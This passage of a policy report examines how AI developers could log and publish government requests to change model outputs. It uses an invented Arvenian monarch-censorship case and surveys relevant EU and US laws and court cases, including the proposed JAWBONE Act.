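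The Global Network Initiative's guidance for AI companies comes closest to a rule on record-keeping. It applies to AI the record-keeping practices that the initiative's assessors already ask about, including a plan for dealing with officials who won't put a demand in writing. Under the guidance, both the company and the government should document each intervention. The initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, a summary for companies, adds that AI safety staff should help assess government demands. Those staff are also more likely than the lawyers to know which part of the training changed. The initiative is more cautious about publication and recommends disclosing interventions "where feasible".

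### A form with nine fields

A developer could turn these proposals into a form and fill it out for each request. Some of the fields below follow platform practice, and others are new.

| Field | What the developer records | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting body | The agency and office, and anyone who passed the request on | Platform practice: Google sorts senders by type, and Lumen's copies often name the agency |
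| Legal basis | The law or order cited, or "none" | Platform practice, with "none" added for informal pressure |
| Date | When the request arrived and when the change reached users | The request date is on Lumen's copies; the release date is new |
| Exact request | The official's words, or a note of the conversation | Platform practice for letters and orders; new for conversations |
| Stage touched | Data, pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation, system prompt, filter or availability | New |
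| Action taken | What the developer changed, declined to change or had already planned | Adapted from Google's outcome categories |
| Models and regions affected | Each version and country, and known products built on the model | Platforms list countries; models and products are new |
| Measured effect | Test results from before and after the change | New, in place of a count of removed items |
| Expiry or review date | When the change lapses, or when the developer will reconsider it | Mostly new, though Meta reviews whether some automatic blocks are still necessary |

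The developer would report total requests and total changes separately, much as Google reports both requests and items. The totals could differ because a single email from an official could lead to changes in three models or to none.

The developer would have to complete the form even if it concluded that its own guidelines already justified the change. Otherwise the request would go unrecorded, as the London police's request about drill music did in Meta's figures. If the developer had planned the change before the official called, it could say so under "action taken" and give the date of the plan.

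When an official makes a request by phone, the employee who took the call could write a note the same day and email it to the official for confirmation. Even an official who didn't reply would know that a record existed. The note would also give the developer's lawyers stronger evidence than the employee's memory if the official later denied making the request.

The developer could withhold or delay dangerous details, as it would when publishing officials' letters, but it would still publish the agency, the date and the stage.

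Measuring the effect would take the most work. The Oversight Board's tests provide a starting point, including a separate definition of refusal for each type of request, but they did not cover how a user's language or location affects the answers. A developer would have to run the tests inside the requesting country as well, and in its main languages. Otherwise, a filter that applied only there would appear to have no effect. The developer would also need to score the answers that the model did give.

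A review date is especially useful for training because a change can persist just because nobody removes it. The developer could schedule the review for when it selects data for its next model, since that is the easiest time to leave the examples out. If a standing law, such as China's training standard, has no expiry date, the developer would keep one entry for the law and update it with each new model.

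### An invented request from a kingdom

The following case and its figures are invented. On 3 February, the communications ministry of the kingdom of Arvenia emails a developer. It asks that the company's chatbot "produce no criticism of the monarch" and cites no law. The developer could comply at four stages.

The developer could add a filter that checks answers given to users in Arvenia and blocks any that criticise the monarch. Some Arvenians could avoid the filter by disguising their location. The developer could show a notice with each blocked answer, count the blocked answers as a platform counts withheld posts, and switch the filter off within minutes. The filter would still censor political speech that is lawful under the human rights standards the Board applies, but only for users in Arvenia.

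The developer could instead add a sentence to the chatbot's system prompt telling the model not to criticise Arvenia's monarch. Unless the developer used a separate prompt for each country, the instruction would affect everyone who used the chatbot. It would usually not affect products that other companies built on the model, because those companies would usually write their own prompts. The developer could publish the exact sentence and delete it as quickly as it could remove the filter. However, the model might interpret the sentence too broadly and refuse to summarise a history book about the royal family.

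A third option is to add 400 fine-tuning examples in which the model politely declines to criticise the monarch. The restriction would then be in the model's weights for every user of the new version, including a student in Canada and the customers of a bank in Brazil. The model might also decline to criticise other monarchs. To undo the change, the developer could return to the previous version and lose the update's other improvements, or retrain without the examples and test the model again. If it had already released the weights, it could not change the copies people had downloaded.

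Finally, the developer could delete news articles that criticise the monarch before it pretrains its next model. Current users would notice nothing, but the next model might never have read about a corruption case at the palace. It would then still answer questions about the monarch but leave the case out. Connecting the model to a search engine might restore some of the missing facts. Otherwise the developer would have to put the articles back, assuming it had kept them, and repeat at least part of the pretraining. The deleted articles would probably also have contained information about Arvenia's courts and economy, which nobody had asked the developer to remove.

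The Global Network Initiative makes the same point in general terms. It warns governments that restricting a model's inputs to control its outputs is likely to have disproportionate and unintended consequences, whereas they can tailor limits on outputs more narrowly.

#### Measuring the fine-tuned version

Suppose the developer chooses the fine-tuning examples. It has already prepared 500 prompts asking for criticism of Arvenia's monarch, and it sends them to the model from outside Arvenia before and after the change. The old version refuses 30 of them (6%) and the new version refuses 90 (18%), a rise of 12 percentage points.

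Another set of 500 prompts would have given a slightly different result. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error, which for two separate samples is:

√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 500 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.020, or about 2 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about 8 to 16 points. If testers repeated the exercise many times with new prompts, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise. Using the same prompts both times, as the developer does here, usually makes the estimate more precise than this formula implies.

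The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 500 prompts were 50 requests, each worded in ten ways, the model would tend to treat the ten wordings alike. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between wordings, the interval would widen to roughly 4 to 20 points. Labelling errors matter less. In its final check, the Oversight Board's software correctly labelled 201 of 206 refusals and mislabelled 5 of 184 other answers as refusals. At those error rates, true refusal rates of 6% and 18% would be measured as about 8% and 20%, and the difference between them would shrink only slightly.

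The result is good evidence that the new version refuses these requests more often than the old one, including for users outside Arvenia. If those users sent 100,000 requests like the test prompts each month, the new version would refuse about 12,000 more of them than the old one.

The result doesn't prove that the 400 examples caused the rise, because the same update may have included other safety training. Testing prompts about other monarchs would help, but the developer can run a better experiment that outsiders can't. It can fine-tune the same starting model twice, once with the 400 examples and once without, and compare the results. For deleted pretraining data, the equivalent experiment would mean training two models almost from scratch, so a developer would probably have to use small models and accept a rougher answer.

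Even that experiment would show only what the examples did. The evidence that the ministry's email led the developer to add them would have to come from the other fields and the documents behind them. A completed entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Requesting body | Communications ministry, Arvenia |
| Legal basis | None cited |
| Date | Request received 3 February; new version released 20 April |
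| Exact request | "Produce no criticism of the monarch" (email published in full) |
| Stage touched | Fine-tuning |
| Action taken | Added 400 examples of polite refusals |
| Models and regions affected | Version 5 in all countries, and products built on it |
| Measured effect | Refusals outside Arvenia rose from 6% to 18% on 500 prompts (interval 8 to 16 points); tone of other answers not yet scored |
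| Expiry or review date | 1 October, before data selection for version 6 |

A reader might reasonably ask why a ministry's request with no legal basis had changed answers in every country. The developer would have to answer the same question internally when it completed the form, and might decide to use a regional filter or refuse the request instead.

### Cases without an ordinary request

#### Anticipatory caution

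Developers sometimes change a model because they expect trouble from a government that hasn't contacted them. A lawyer might read about prosecutions in Arvenia and recommend more caution, or a company might retrain its model after the FTC publishes a proposal. The form's first four fields would then be partly empty.

The developer could list such changes separately, naming the law or statement it was responding to, and leave them out of the count of requests. A simple test for what to include is whether any written reason for the change mentions a government, an official or a law. This is more practical than asking whether the developer would have made the change anyway, which would be hard to settle. However, staff could learn to avoid the test by writing "user safety" instead.

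The Oversight Board also wants developers to look for, report and correct restrictions that a model has absorbed from its training text. These findings belong with the developer's test results, since no one decided to put the restrictions in the model.

#### Procurement terms

A government that buys AI can set conditions for every vendor at once, as the US administration did with its rules on ideological neutrality. The developer could record each set of conditions as one request, dated when the government published it, even if many agencies later used it. The field for models and regions would be the most informative, because it would show whether the developer had changed only the version it sold to the government or the version everyone used.

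A developer that changed nothing should still complete an entry if it told the government that its existing model met the conditions. Testers could then check that statement against the model's answers.

#### Seconded officials

Suppose Arvenia's communications ministry lends an official to the developer for a year to advise on regional policy. In a routine meeting, the official suggests a guideline on "respectful treatment of heads of state", and the team adopts it. The developer has received no email from the ministry and may consider the guideline its own idea.

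The developer could treat a suggestion about the model's answers as a government request if it came from anyone who was still employed by a government or due to return to a government job. It could also publish a list of secondments from government, with the ministry, team and dates for each. Applying the rule to everything a seconded person did would be excessive, since a government security specialist who fixed a software bug would not be changing what the model says. The rule would not cover former officials who had left government permanently, unless they passed on a request from former colleagues.

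#### Open-weight models that others change

If a developer releases a model's weights, another company can fine-tune them at a ministry's request without telling the original developer. The company that makes the change has to report it, because nobody else has the facts. Its entry should name the original model so that testers can compare the two versions. The original developer can include its own entries in the model card so that anyone adapting the model knows what restrictions it already has.

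In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan suggests that the public could also benefit if companies published specs for the models they adapt. A company that sells a legal assistant, for example, knows more about how the assistant should answer legal questions than the original developer does. This would help with established companies, but someone who anonymously uploads an altered model is unlikely to publish a spec or complete a form, so testing the model may be the only way to find the change.

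### Checking entries against a model spec

Chan, who works at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, mainly proposes that developers report how closely their models follow their specs. His proposal covers model behaviour in general, but it could also help outsiders check a developer's entries on government requests.

Chan wants developers to publish test results for each behaviour in the spec, or explain why they haven't tested it. They would report again after release, because people use models in ways that tests don't anticipate, such as extremely long conversations. They would also keep an easy-to-find list of serious violations that describes the severity, investigation and remedy for each.

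Suppose the developer in the Arvenian case had promised in its spec to treat all heads of state alike. Its regular adherence results would show that the refusal rate for prompts about Arvenia's monarch rose from 6% to 18% between two versions. If the developer had listed no government request for that period, testers and journalists would know to ask about the increase. If it had listed the request but reported no measurable effect, the adherence results would contradict the entry.

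This would work only if the developer published detailed results. If the 500 Arvenian prompts were part of a set of 50,000, the 60 extra refusals would lower the overall adherence score by only 0.12 percentage points, which nobody would notice. Chan recommends reporting results separately for each part of a broad principle, such as "do not lie" as a part of honesty. Checking for government influence would also require separate results for each country.

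Chan also wants developers to describe how they make their models follow the spec. A developer could explain how it uses the spec when creating training data, who is responsible for adherence, and whether employees may report serious violations to outsiders. An auditor looking for unlisted requests could start with the people and procedures in that description.

Chan mentions hardware-signed attestation for system prompts. The computer running the model produces a cryptographic proof of what it is running, which outsiders could use to confirm that the prompt in use matches the published one, although this might slow the service. If Arvenia's ministry had asked for a sentence in the system prompt, the developer could not secretly leave it out of the published version. The proof would not show who had asked for it.

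Adherence reports also have weaknesses. Chan points out that outsiders may be unable to verify the results, that details of training data may be too commercially sensitive to publish, and that different developers' tests may not be comparable. A score of 95% may also mean little if nobody knows how difficult the behaviour is to teach. He also worries that developers under pressure to show good results would make their specs vaguer or leave out difficult promises. When he wrote, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specs.

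A developer could also satisfy a government by changing the spec. If it replaced "treat all heads of state alike" with "treat heads of state with the respect customary in their countries", a model that refused to criticise Arvenia's monarch might score 100% for following the new spec. The developer would therefore have to keep a dated copy of every version of its spec and complete the request form for changes to the spec as well as the model.

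## Which laws require, limit or forbid such disclosure?

The main transparency laws in the European Union, California and New York would not require the developer in the Arvenian case to report the ministry's email. EU law makes online services count certain government orders, while newer AI laws make developers publish safety plans or describe their training data. A bill before the US Senate would instead make federal agencies disclose their requests to AI companies.

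### Laws that require reporting

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to search engines and to services that carry or store other people's content. At least once a year, all but small companies must publish the number of orders they received from authorities in EU countries. They must sort the orders by country and type of illegal content, and give the median time they took to comply.

The rule covers orders "including" those under the Act's articles on illegal content and user data, so it may cover slightly more orders than the figures OpenAI publishes. For example, a German court's order that a company stop its chatbot from repeating a defamatory claim might count even if it named no web address. The Arvenian email would not count, because it came from outside the EU and had no legal force.

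It is also unclear which parts of a chatbot the Act covers. A search function that links to other people's pages, or a catalogue of user-built chatbots, resembles the services legislators had in mind. Answers the model writes itself are harder to fit under the Act, because the company is not storing or passing on anyone else's content. A developer that only licenses its model to other businesses may not be covered at all.

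The Act's rules on notifying users have a similar limit. If an authority orders a company to remove a customised chatbot that mocks a king, the company must tell the chatbot's creator about the order, the reasons for it, where it applies and how to challenge it. Someone who asks the standard chatbot for a verse mocking the king and gets a refusal has no right to this information, because the company has not restricted anything that person posted.

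One part of the Act does cover officials who make requests without legal force. Police units can apply to become trusted flaggers, and platforms must give priority to trusted flaggers' reports of illegal content. Every trusted flagger must publish yearly how many notices it sent to each platform and what the platform did in response. If this rule had applied to London's police, their requests about drill music might have been easier to count. But trusted flaggers report specific items of content, so the rule would not cover a request to retrain a model.

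Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that put new general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of the training content. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main sources and describe the measures they used to remove material that is illegal under EU law. A summary could therefore reveal in general terms that a developer filtered its data to obey the law, but the template has no entry for a ministry's request or for another country's censorship rules.

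Developers must also keep technical documentation that explains how they trained the model and why they made their key design choices. If a developer added 400 examples because a ministry asked for them, an honest explanation might mention the ministry. But developers give this documentation only to regulators that ask for it, and the regulators must keep it confidential. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter version. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

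In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers show they comply. It includes a form for the documentation and a chapter on severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It has no provision for developers to report government requests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Developers of the most powerful models must publish basic information when they release one, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Serious safety incidents must be reported to a state office within 15 days. None of these duties would require a developer to disclose a government's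 request to spare a king from satire. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but that would not normally help an engineer who knew only that a minister had made such a request.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes the same approach but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It would not require developers to report a government request to change a model's answers either.

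A less prominent California law, AB 2013, comes a little closer to requiring such disclosure. Developers must summarise the datasets behind a generative AI system and state the purpose of any cleaning or modification. A developer that had deleted articles at a ministry's request would have to describe that deletion. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a general phrase would probably be enough.

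### Laws that forbid disclosure

Some governments can forbid the recipient of a demand to mention it. In the United States, the FBI can send a company a national security letter, which demands customer records without a judge's prior approval and usually comes with a secrecy requirement. A surveillance court that meets in secret issues other orders. The dispute over how to count these letters and orders is the nearest American precedent for reporting secret requests about models, although they are mainly ways of obtaining information and none is designed to change what a chatbot says.

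In 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft transparency report with the exact number of national security demands it had received between July and December 2013. The FBI decided the numbers were classified and allowed Twitter to publish only a redacted version. Companies could report such demands only in bands. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) explains that a company that received 20 national security letters had to report "0–499", as did one with 498 or none.

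Congress wrote the bands into law in 2015 and gave companies several reporting formats. A company can publish a combined total every six months in bands of 250, or a yearly total in bands of 100 if it waits an extra year. OpenAI and Anthropic use these formats.

Twitter sued for the right to publish its exact figures and lost. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, decided in March 2023, a federal appeals court in California applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech. The government had to show that the restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The judges read classified evidence and accepted that the exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out how the government conducts surveillance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the decision "a new low in judicial deference". The figures were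 nearly ten years old when the appeals court ruled, which makes its deference hard to defend on the public evidence.

#### Bands for requests about models

Bands for secret requests about a model's answers would have to be much narrower, since a developer might receive only a few a year. It could report requests and the changes it made to training separately, each as "none", "1–9" or "10 or more". If three agencies made secret requests and the developer changed its fine-tuning after one of them, it would report 1–9 requests and 1–9 changes. Readers would learn that a secret request had affected the model, but not who made it or which subject it concerned.

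A government could object that the difference between "none" and "1–9" is itself sensitive. That objection is stronger for surveillance, because a suspect who learns that agents are monitoring one service can move to another. It is weaker for influence on AI outputs, because anyone who uses the model can observe a change in its answers. But separate counts for each country or subject could still expose an intelligence interest, so the developer might have to combine them.

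#### Classified contracts and product changes

A classified contract could also dictate how a model answers. An employee who published its terms could face prosecution, and the company could lose its permission to do classified work. This secrecy does the public little harm if the model runs only on the agency's own network, but more if the developer builds the same change into its commercial model, because the secret terms would then affect everyone who uses that model. The developer could keep the two versions separate and publicly commit to doing so.

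Britain already allows secrecy about changes to a product. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can issue a notice requiring a communications company to maintain the technical ability to give authorities access to messages, and the company may not reveal the notice without permission. In February 2025, after newspapers reported that Apple had received one, the company withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. Users could see that the feature was gone, but Apple could not confirm the notice. A company could likewise be barred from confirming a secret order to change an AI model, and users would be less likely to see the change.

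#### Censorship instructions as secrets

In China, disclosing a censorship instruction can be a serious crime. In 2005 a court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for sending state secrets abroad. He had emailed a foreign website a summary of the authorities' instructions to his newspaper about how to cover the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. An employee who leaked a regulator's private list of topics for a chatbot to avoid could face a similar charge, even though China publishes the standard that requires developers to keep such lists.

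India's rules for blocking online content require "strict confidentiality" about the requests, the complaints and the action taken. This requirement helps explain why Twitter withheld some Indian requests from Lumen. India's public advisory on AI models shows that the government does not always want secrecy, but a developer that received a confidential blocking order could not assume it was free to publish the order.

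A multinational developer might therefore be allowed to report a request in one country and be punished for reporting it in another. It could publish a list of countries whose laws prevent full reporting, as long as the list did not reveal a particular government order. Where even that is illegal, staff in the country would bear much of the risk of publishing it.

### Limits on compelling companies to report

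A US law that required developers to report government contacts would compel speech, which the First Amendment restricts just as it restricts censorship. California ran into this problem with AB 587, a 2022 law that required large social media platforms to report to the state's attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Platforms also had to give detailed figures on the posts they had acted against in those categories.

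X sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had earlier ruled against Twitter, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The state had argued that they were ordinary consumer disclosures. Courts allow the government to require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not too burdensome.

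The judges thought the reports required more than that, because a company had to fit its policies into the state's politically charged categories and so express a view about what counts as hate speech or disinformation. The reports were also not advertisements or offers to customers. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found the law too broad for its stated aim of helping consumers understand platforms' policies. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions, but the duty to post terms of service remained.

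A list of government contacts would probably fare better, because a developer can give an agency's name, a date and the words of a letter without expressing an opinion. Each field that requires judgement adds risk. If a law made the developer label each contact as "persuasion" or "coercion", the developer would have to take a position on a contested legal question. It would be safer to require the exact request and any law it cited, and let readers decide which it was.

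Even a factual list might not pass, because a court could decide that contacts with officials are a political matter and not information about a product. Developers could answer that argument only for requests that changed the model, since customers have an obvious interest in knowing why a product behaves as it does. Under strict scrutiny, a court would also ask whether the government could achieve the same result without compelling speech. The government could do so for federal requests by publishing its own records, but a US legislature has no such alternative for requests from Arvenia.

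The recipient of the reports matters too. Supporters of AB 587 hoped that disclosure would push platforms to act against more posts that were hateful or false, so X could present the law as pressure on speech. A law that sent developers' reports to an attorney general with strong views about chatbots would invite the same complaint. Publishing the reports to everyone at the same time would weaken that complaint.

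### Limits on the pressure itself

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2024 set out when government pressure on a company violates the First Amendment and who can sue over it. *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a 2018 school shooting in Florida. She allegedly told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed to scale back that business.

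The justices unanimously held that the NRA could sue if these allegations were true. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade businesses to drop it. They violate the First Amendment if their conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's power over the business, what the official said, and how the business reacted. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as an open threat. By that reasoning, a regulator who offered to drop a privacy investigation if a developer's chatbot stopped criticising the president would have a very weak legal defence.

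The NRA established the principle but did not win damages from Vullo. After the case returned to the Second Circuit, that court granted her qualified immunity in *NRA v. Vullo* (2025). Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The Supreme Court refused to review the decision on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

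#### How the Murthy plaintiffs failed to prove cause

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused dozens of federal officials and agencies of pressing platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case, so it did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that an official would soon cause a platform to restrict their own speech.

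The plaintiffs had thousands of pages of communications but could rarely connect any of them to a particular restriction. Louisiana and Missouri relied on Facebook's action against a state representative's post about children and the vaccine, but never said when Facebook had acted. Three doctors complained about restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn, yet pointed to White House communications with Facebook. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed the FBI for a restriction that Twitter had imposed under its rule on intimate images. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the best case, but Facebook had begun restricting her content before almost all of the communications she cited.

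The platforms also had their own reasons to remove false health claims, so the Court required plaintiffs to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's speech on that topic.

A developer's log could supply most of those facts. Internal documents can also reveal the purpose of a request. Volokh describes a case in which an Illinois sheriff urged Visa and Mastercard to stop doing business with Backpage, a website that ran adverts for sexual services. The appeals court relied partly on a staff memo that proposed "reminders" of the card companies' own legal liability. A log could also quickly defeat a weak lawsuit by showing that the developer had planned the change before the official called.

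People affected by a change to a model might lack standing to sue even if they could prove that a government caused it. The *Murthy* plaintiffs also claimed a right to read what others would have posted, and the Court said that a listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. It is unclear what would count as that connection for a student in Canada whose chatbot declines to discuss a king. The developer would have a much simpler case, but it may not want to sue a government that regulates it or buys its products.

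A court order against the officials might also fail to remedy the harm. The Court noted that platforms could keep enforcing a policy even if officials had originally coerced them into it. The problem is greater with training, because even if a judge forbade an agency to contact the developer again, the 400 examples would still influence the model until the developer retrained it.

#### The settlement in 2026

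After the ruling, the case returned to the district court. The Trump administration, which took over the defence in 2025, had little wish to defend its predecessor, and the two sides settled in March 2026. The settlement took the form of a consent decree, which a court can enforce. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the decree binds only the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It forbids them to threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube in order to suppress the plaintiffs' protected speech. It lasts ten years, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

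The decree does not cover AI developers. It also allows the agencies to tell a platform that a post is false or harmful, as long as they make no threat. By its terms, the decree is not an admission, and no court found the plaintiffs' account true. DiResta argues that both sides benefited politically from an official document that seemed to confirm that account.

A second settlement, between the State Department and a group that included the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, does require reporting. It bars the department from funding or promoting tools intended to suppress Americans' protected speech, and obliges it to send the media plaintiffs a letter each year on its compliance. The letters keep a few litigants informed, but they are a poor substitute for a public record.

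### Duties on the government

Freedom of information laws let people ask agencies for records of their contacts with AI companies, although the requests the Oversight Board cited, which went to 16 agencies, produced nothing useful. The US law does not cover Congress, so nobody could have used it to obtain Senator Blackburn's letter to Google if she had kept it private. It also lets agencies withhold confidential business information, which might include a developer's explanation of how it changed its training.

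The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would make federal agencies publish such contacts without waiting for a request. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced it on 11 June 2026 as S. 4749, the *Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). No full Senate vote had been reported by early December.

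#### The public record

As introduced, the bill would require agencies to submit their communications with broadcasters, online services and AI providers to a central portal at least every 120 days. This would cover any communication about a system's actual or potential outputs, including communications about the provider's standards and policies. An official's request to add a rating guideline would therefore almost certainly qualify. The definition includes phone calls but, read literally, omits letters sent by post.

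The White House's science office would run a searchable public website describing each communication and identifying every explicit or implied request in it. The office could redact details that freedom of information law protects, but would have to mark the reason and restore the text when the reason expired. Four senior members of Congress would see the full records. Every two years, each agency's inspector general would check whether the agency had wrongly omitted any communications. This would test completeness better than most company audits do, though it would still depend on officials reporting their own calls.

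The exceptions are wide. The portal would omit classified information, communications about child sexual abuse material, and lawful investigations and enforcement. It would also omit an agency's directions about its own official use of an AI system. Tested against publicly known cases, the bill as introduced would have produced a patchy record:

| Government act | Would the portal list it? |
|---|---|
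| A federal official phones a developer to ask for milder answers about the president | Yes, if the official reports the call |
| An agency tells a vendor to meet the rules on ideological neutrality | Probably not, if the directions concern the agency's own use |
| The FTC writes to a developer during a lawful investigation | No |
| Missouri's attorney general writes to chatbot companies | No, because he is a state official |
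| Senator Blackburn writes to Google about Gemma | No, because only executive agencies and independent regulators must submit records |
| India's government complains about Gemini | No |

The developer would remain the only practical source for most of the requests that the portal missed.

#### The right to sue

The bill would also forbid federal officials from coercing a provider into changing its content, and allow anyone harmed to sue for damages. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) says in its summary that they could sue "regardless of whether the jawboning succeeds". Plaintiffs would still need to show an injury, because Congress cannot waive the constitutional requirement of standing, and a threat that a developer ignored might harm nobody except the developer.

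Another provision more directly addresses the problem in *Murthy*. If the government asked a judge to dismiss a case for lack of standing, the judge could give the plaintiff up to 30 days to get relevant evidence, with one possible extension of the same length. A user with good reason to suspect that an official had influenced a model could use that time to request any relevant emails. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the sponsors say they proposed the bill partly because violations are hard to prove.

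The bill is less precise about AI than about platforms. Its ban explicitly covers coercing a platform to change its moderation policy. For AI systems, the ban mentions adding, altering or removing information that the system generates, but not changing training data or guidelines. A court would probably treat pressure to retrain a model as pressure to alter its answers, but adding training data and guidelines to the text would be simple.

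Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that an Energy Department employee could be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, because no federal standards for AI would bring the request within the exception for law enforcement. Cruz disagreed but promised to keep working on the bill's treatment of AI. The committee voted 15 to 13 to reject Cantwell's amendment, which would have removed the portal and the references to communications with AI providers.

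The uranium example is not ideal, since federal law already restricts sensitive nuclear information. The bill also forbids only coercion, not polite requests. But it defines coercion to include implying that unfavourable action is possible, and it lists the agency's power over the company as a factor for judges to consider. An official at a regulator might therefore reasonably hesitate before warning a developer about a dangerous answer. A clear statement that the request has no legal force would help, because the bill lists such disclaimers as another factor.

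The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) endorsed the bill and urged the Senate to pass it quickly. Cruz also agreed to bring a related bill by Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, before the committee. According to Roll Call, Schmitt's bill would remove a social media platform's legal protection for users' posts if the platform made content decisions based on government communications, except those for legitimate law enforcement or national security purposes. A platform that published an official's request and admitted acting on it would give potential plaintiffs evidence against it. Schmitt's bill could therefore discourage companies from keeping the same records that Cruz's bill would require of agencies.

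## What are the main arguments for and against a duty to report?

The JAWBONE Act would make federal agencies disclose their contacts with AI companies. The case for requiring developers to disclose them too rests on four premises:

1. Users cannot see when a government has influenced an answer.
2. Outside tests can reveal a pattern in a model's answers but cannot establish who caused it.
3. The developer often holds the only record of what the government asked for and what changed as a result.
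4. People need to know about the influence in order to contest it.

If all four are true, people can contest most government influence only when developers disclose it. A duty to report would then be justified unless its drawbacks outweighed that benefit.

The first two premises are well supported. The Oversight Board concluded from its tests that users "may suspect but not be able to know or disprove" that government restrictions shape the answers they receive.

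The third needs some qualification, because the government also keeps records and officials sometimes publish their demands. Most contacts are private, however. Álvarez Ugarte sorted 92 events from 2021 that a federal district court described in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. Of these, 67 were emails, calls or meetings and 23 were public announcements. Only two were calls, perhaps because calls leave fewer traces for a court to find. The public learned of the private contacts because a judge ordered the parties to hand over their records. Even a complete government file would rarely show which training examples a developer had added.

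The fourth premise is the weakest. Even if users don't know who wanted a model to refuse to mock a king, they can object to the refusal, and a rival developer can advertise a model that will do it. Users do need a record to hold the right official responsible, but a record may not be enough. A student in Canada cannot vote out a minister in Arvenia, and the *Murthy* plaintiffs had thousands of pages of communications and still lost.

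Records can also help officials who face false accusations. Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) argues that the claims against Biden's officials were misleading, though a few of the officials' requests came close to being improper. If the platforms had published those requests at the time, readers could have judged them without waiting for years of litigation.

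### Does publishing information lead anyone to act?

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examined laws that require developers to describe their training data. They identified three fallacies behind such laws, each of which comes from overlooking a gap. A specification gap exists when the required information doesn't serve the law's purpose, an enforcement gap when nobody makes sure that companies disclose accurately, and an impact gap when accurate information changes neither what readers do nor how companies behave.

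Shen and colleagues describe how poorly US regulators have enforced food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

Reports on government influence could fail in the same ways. A national total, for example, would not help a tester or someone suing an official.

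A duty to report would be difficult to enforce because disclosure can cost a developer more than the penalty for withholding information. California's law on training data names no agency to enforce it, and the consumer law that would probably apply allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may prefer to risk those penalties rather than disclose something that invites a copyright lawsuit. Similarly, a developer could choose to risk a penalty rather than disclose a ministry's letter and risk losing a government contract.

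A duty to report can also lead companies to over-report. After US law made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring it than for omitting it. An AI developer could similarly list every routine meeting with an official, making an important request hard to find.

Shen and colleagues doubt that ordinary consumers would read detailed disclosures, and recommend designing them for journalists, academics and non-profit groups. They also note that consumers can put pressure on a company only if they have an alternative. Users who want help criticizing governments currently have one, because Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks. Users would have less choice if a government pressed every developer at once.

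The platform record suggests that a few specialists act on such information, as the Committee to Protect Journalists did with India's orders. There is little evidence that governments have made fewer requests as a result. The fourth premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Specialists need specific, dated entries to contest government influence on other people's behalf.

### Objections and replies

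#### Retaliation against the developer

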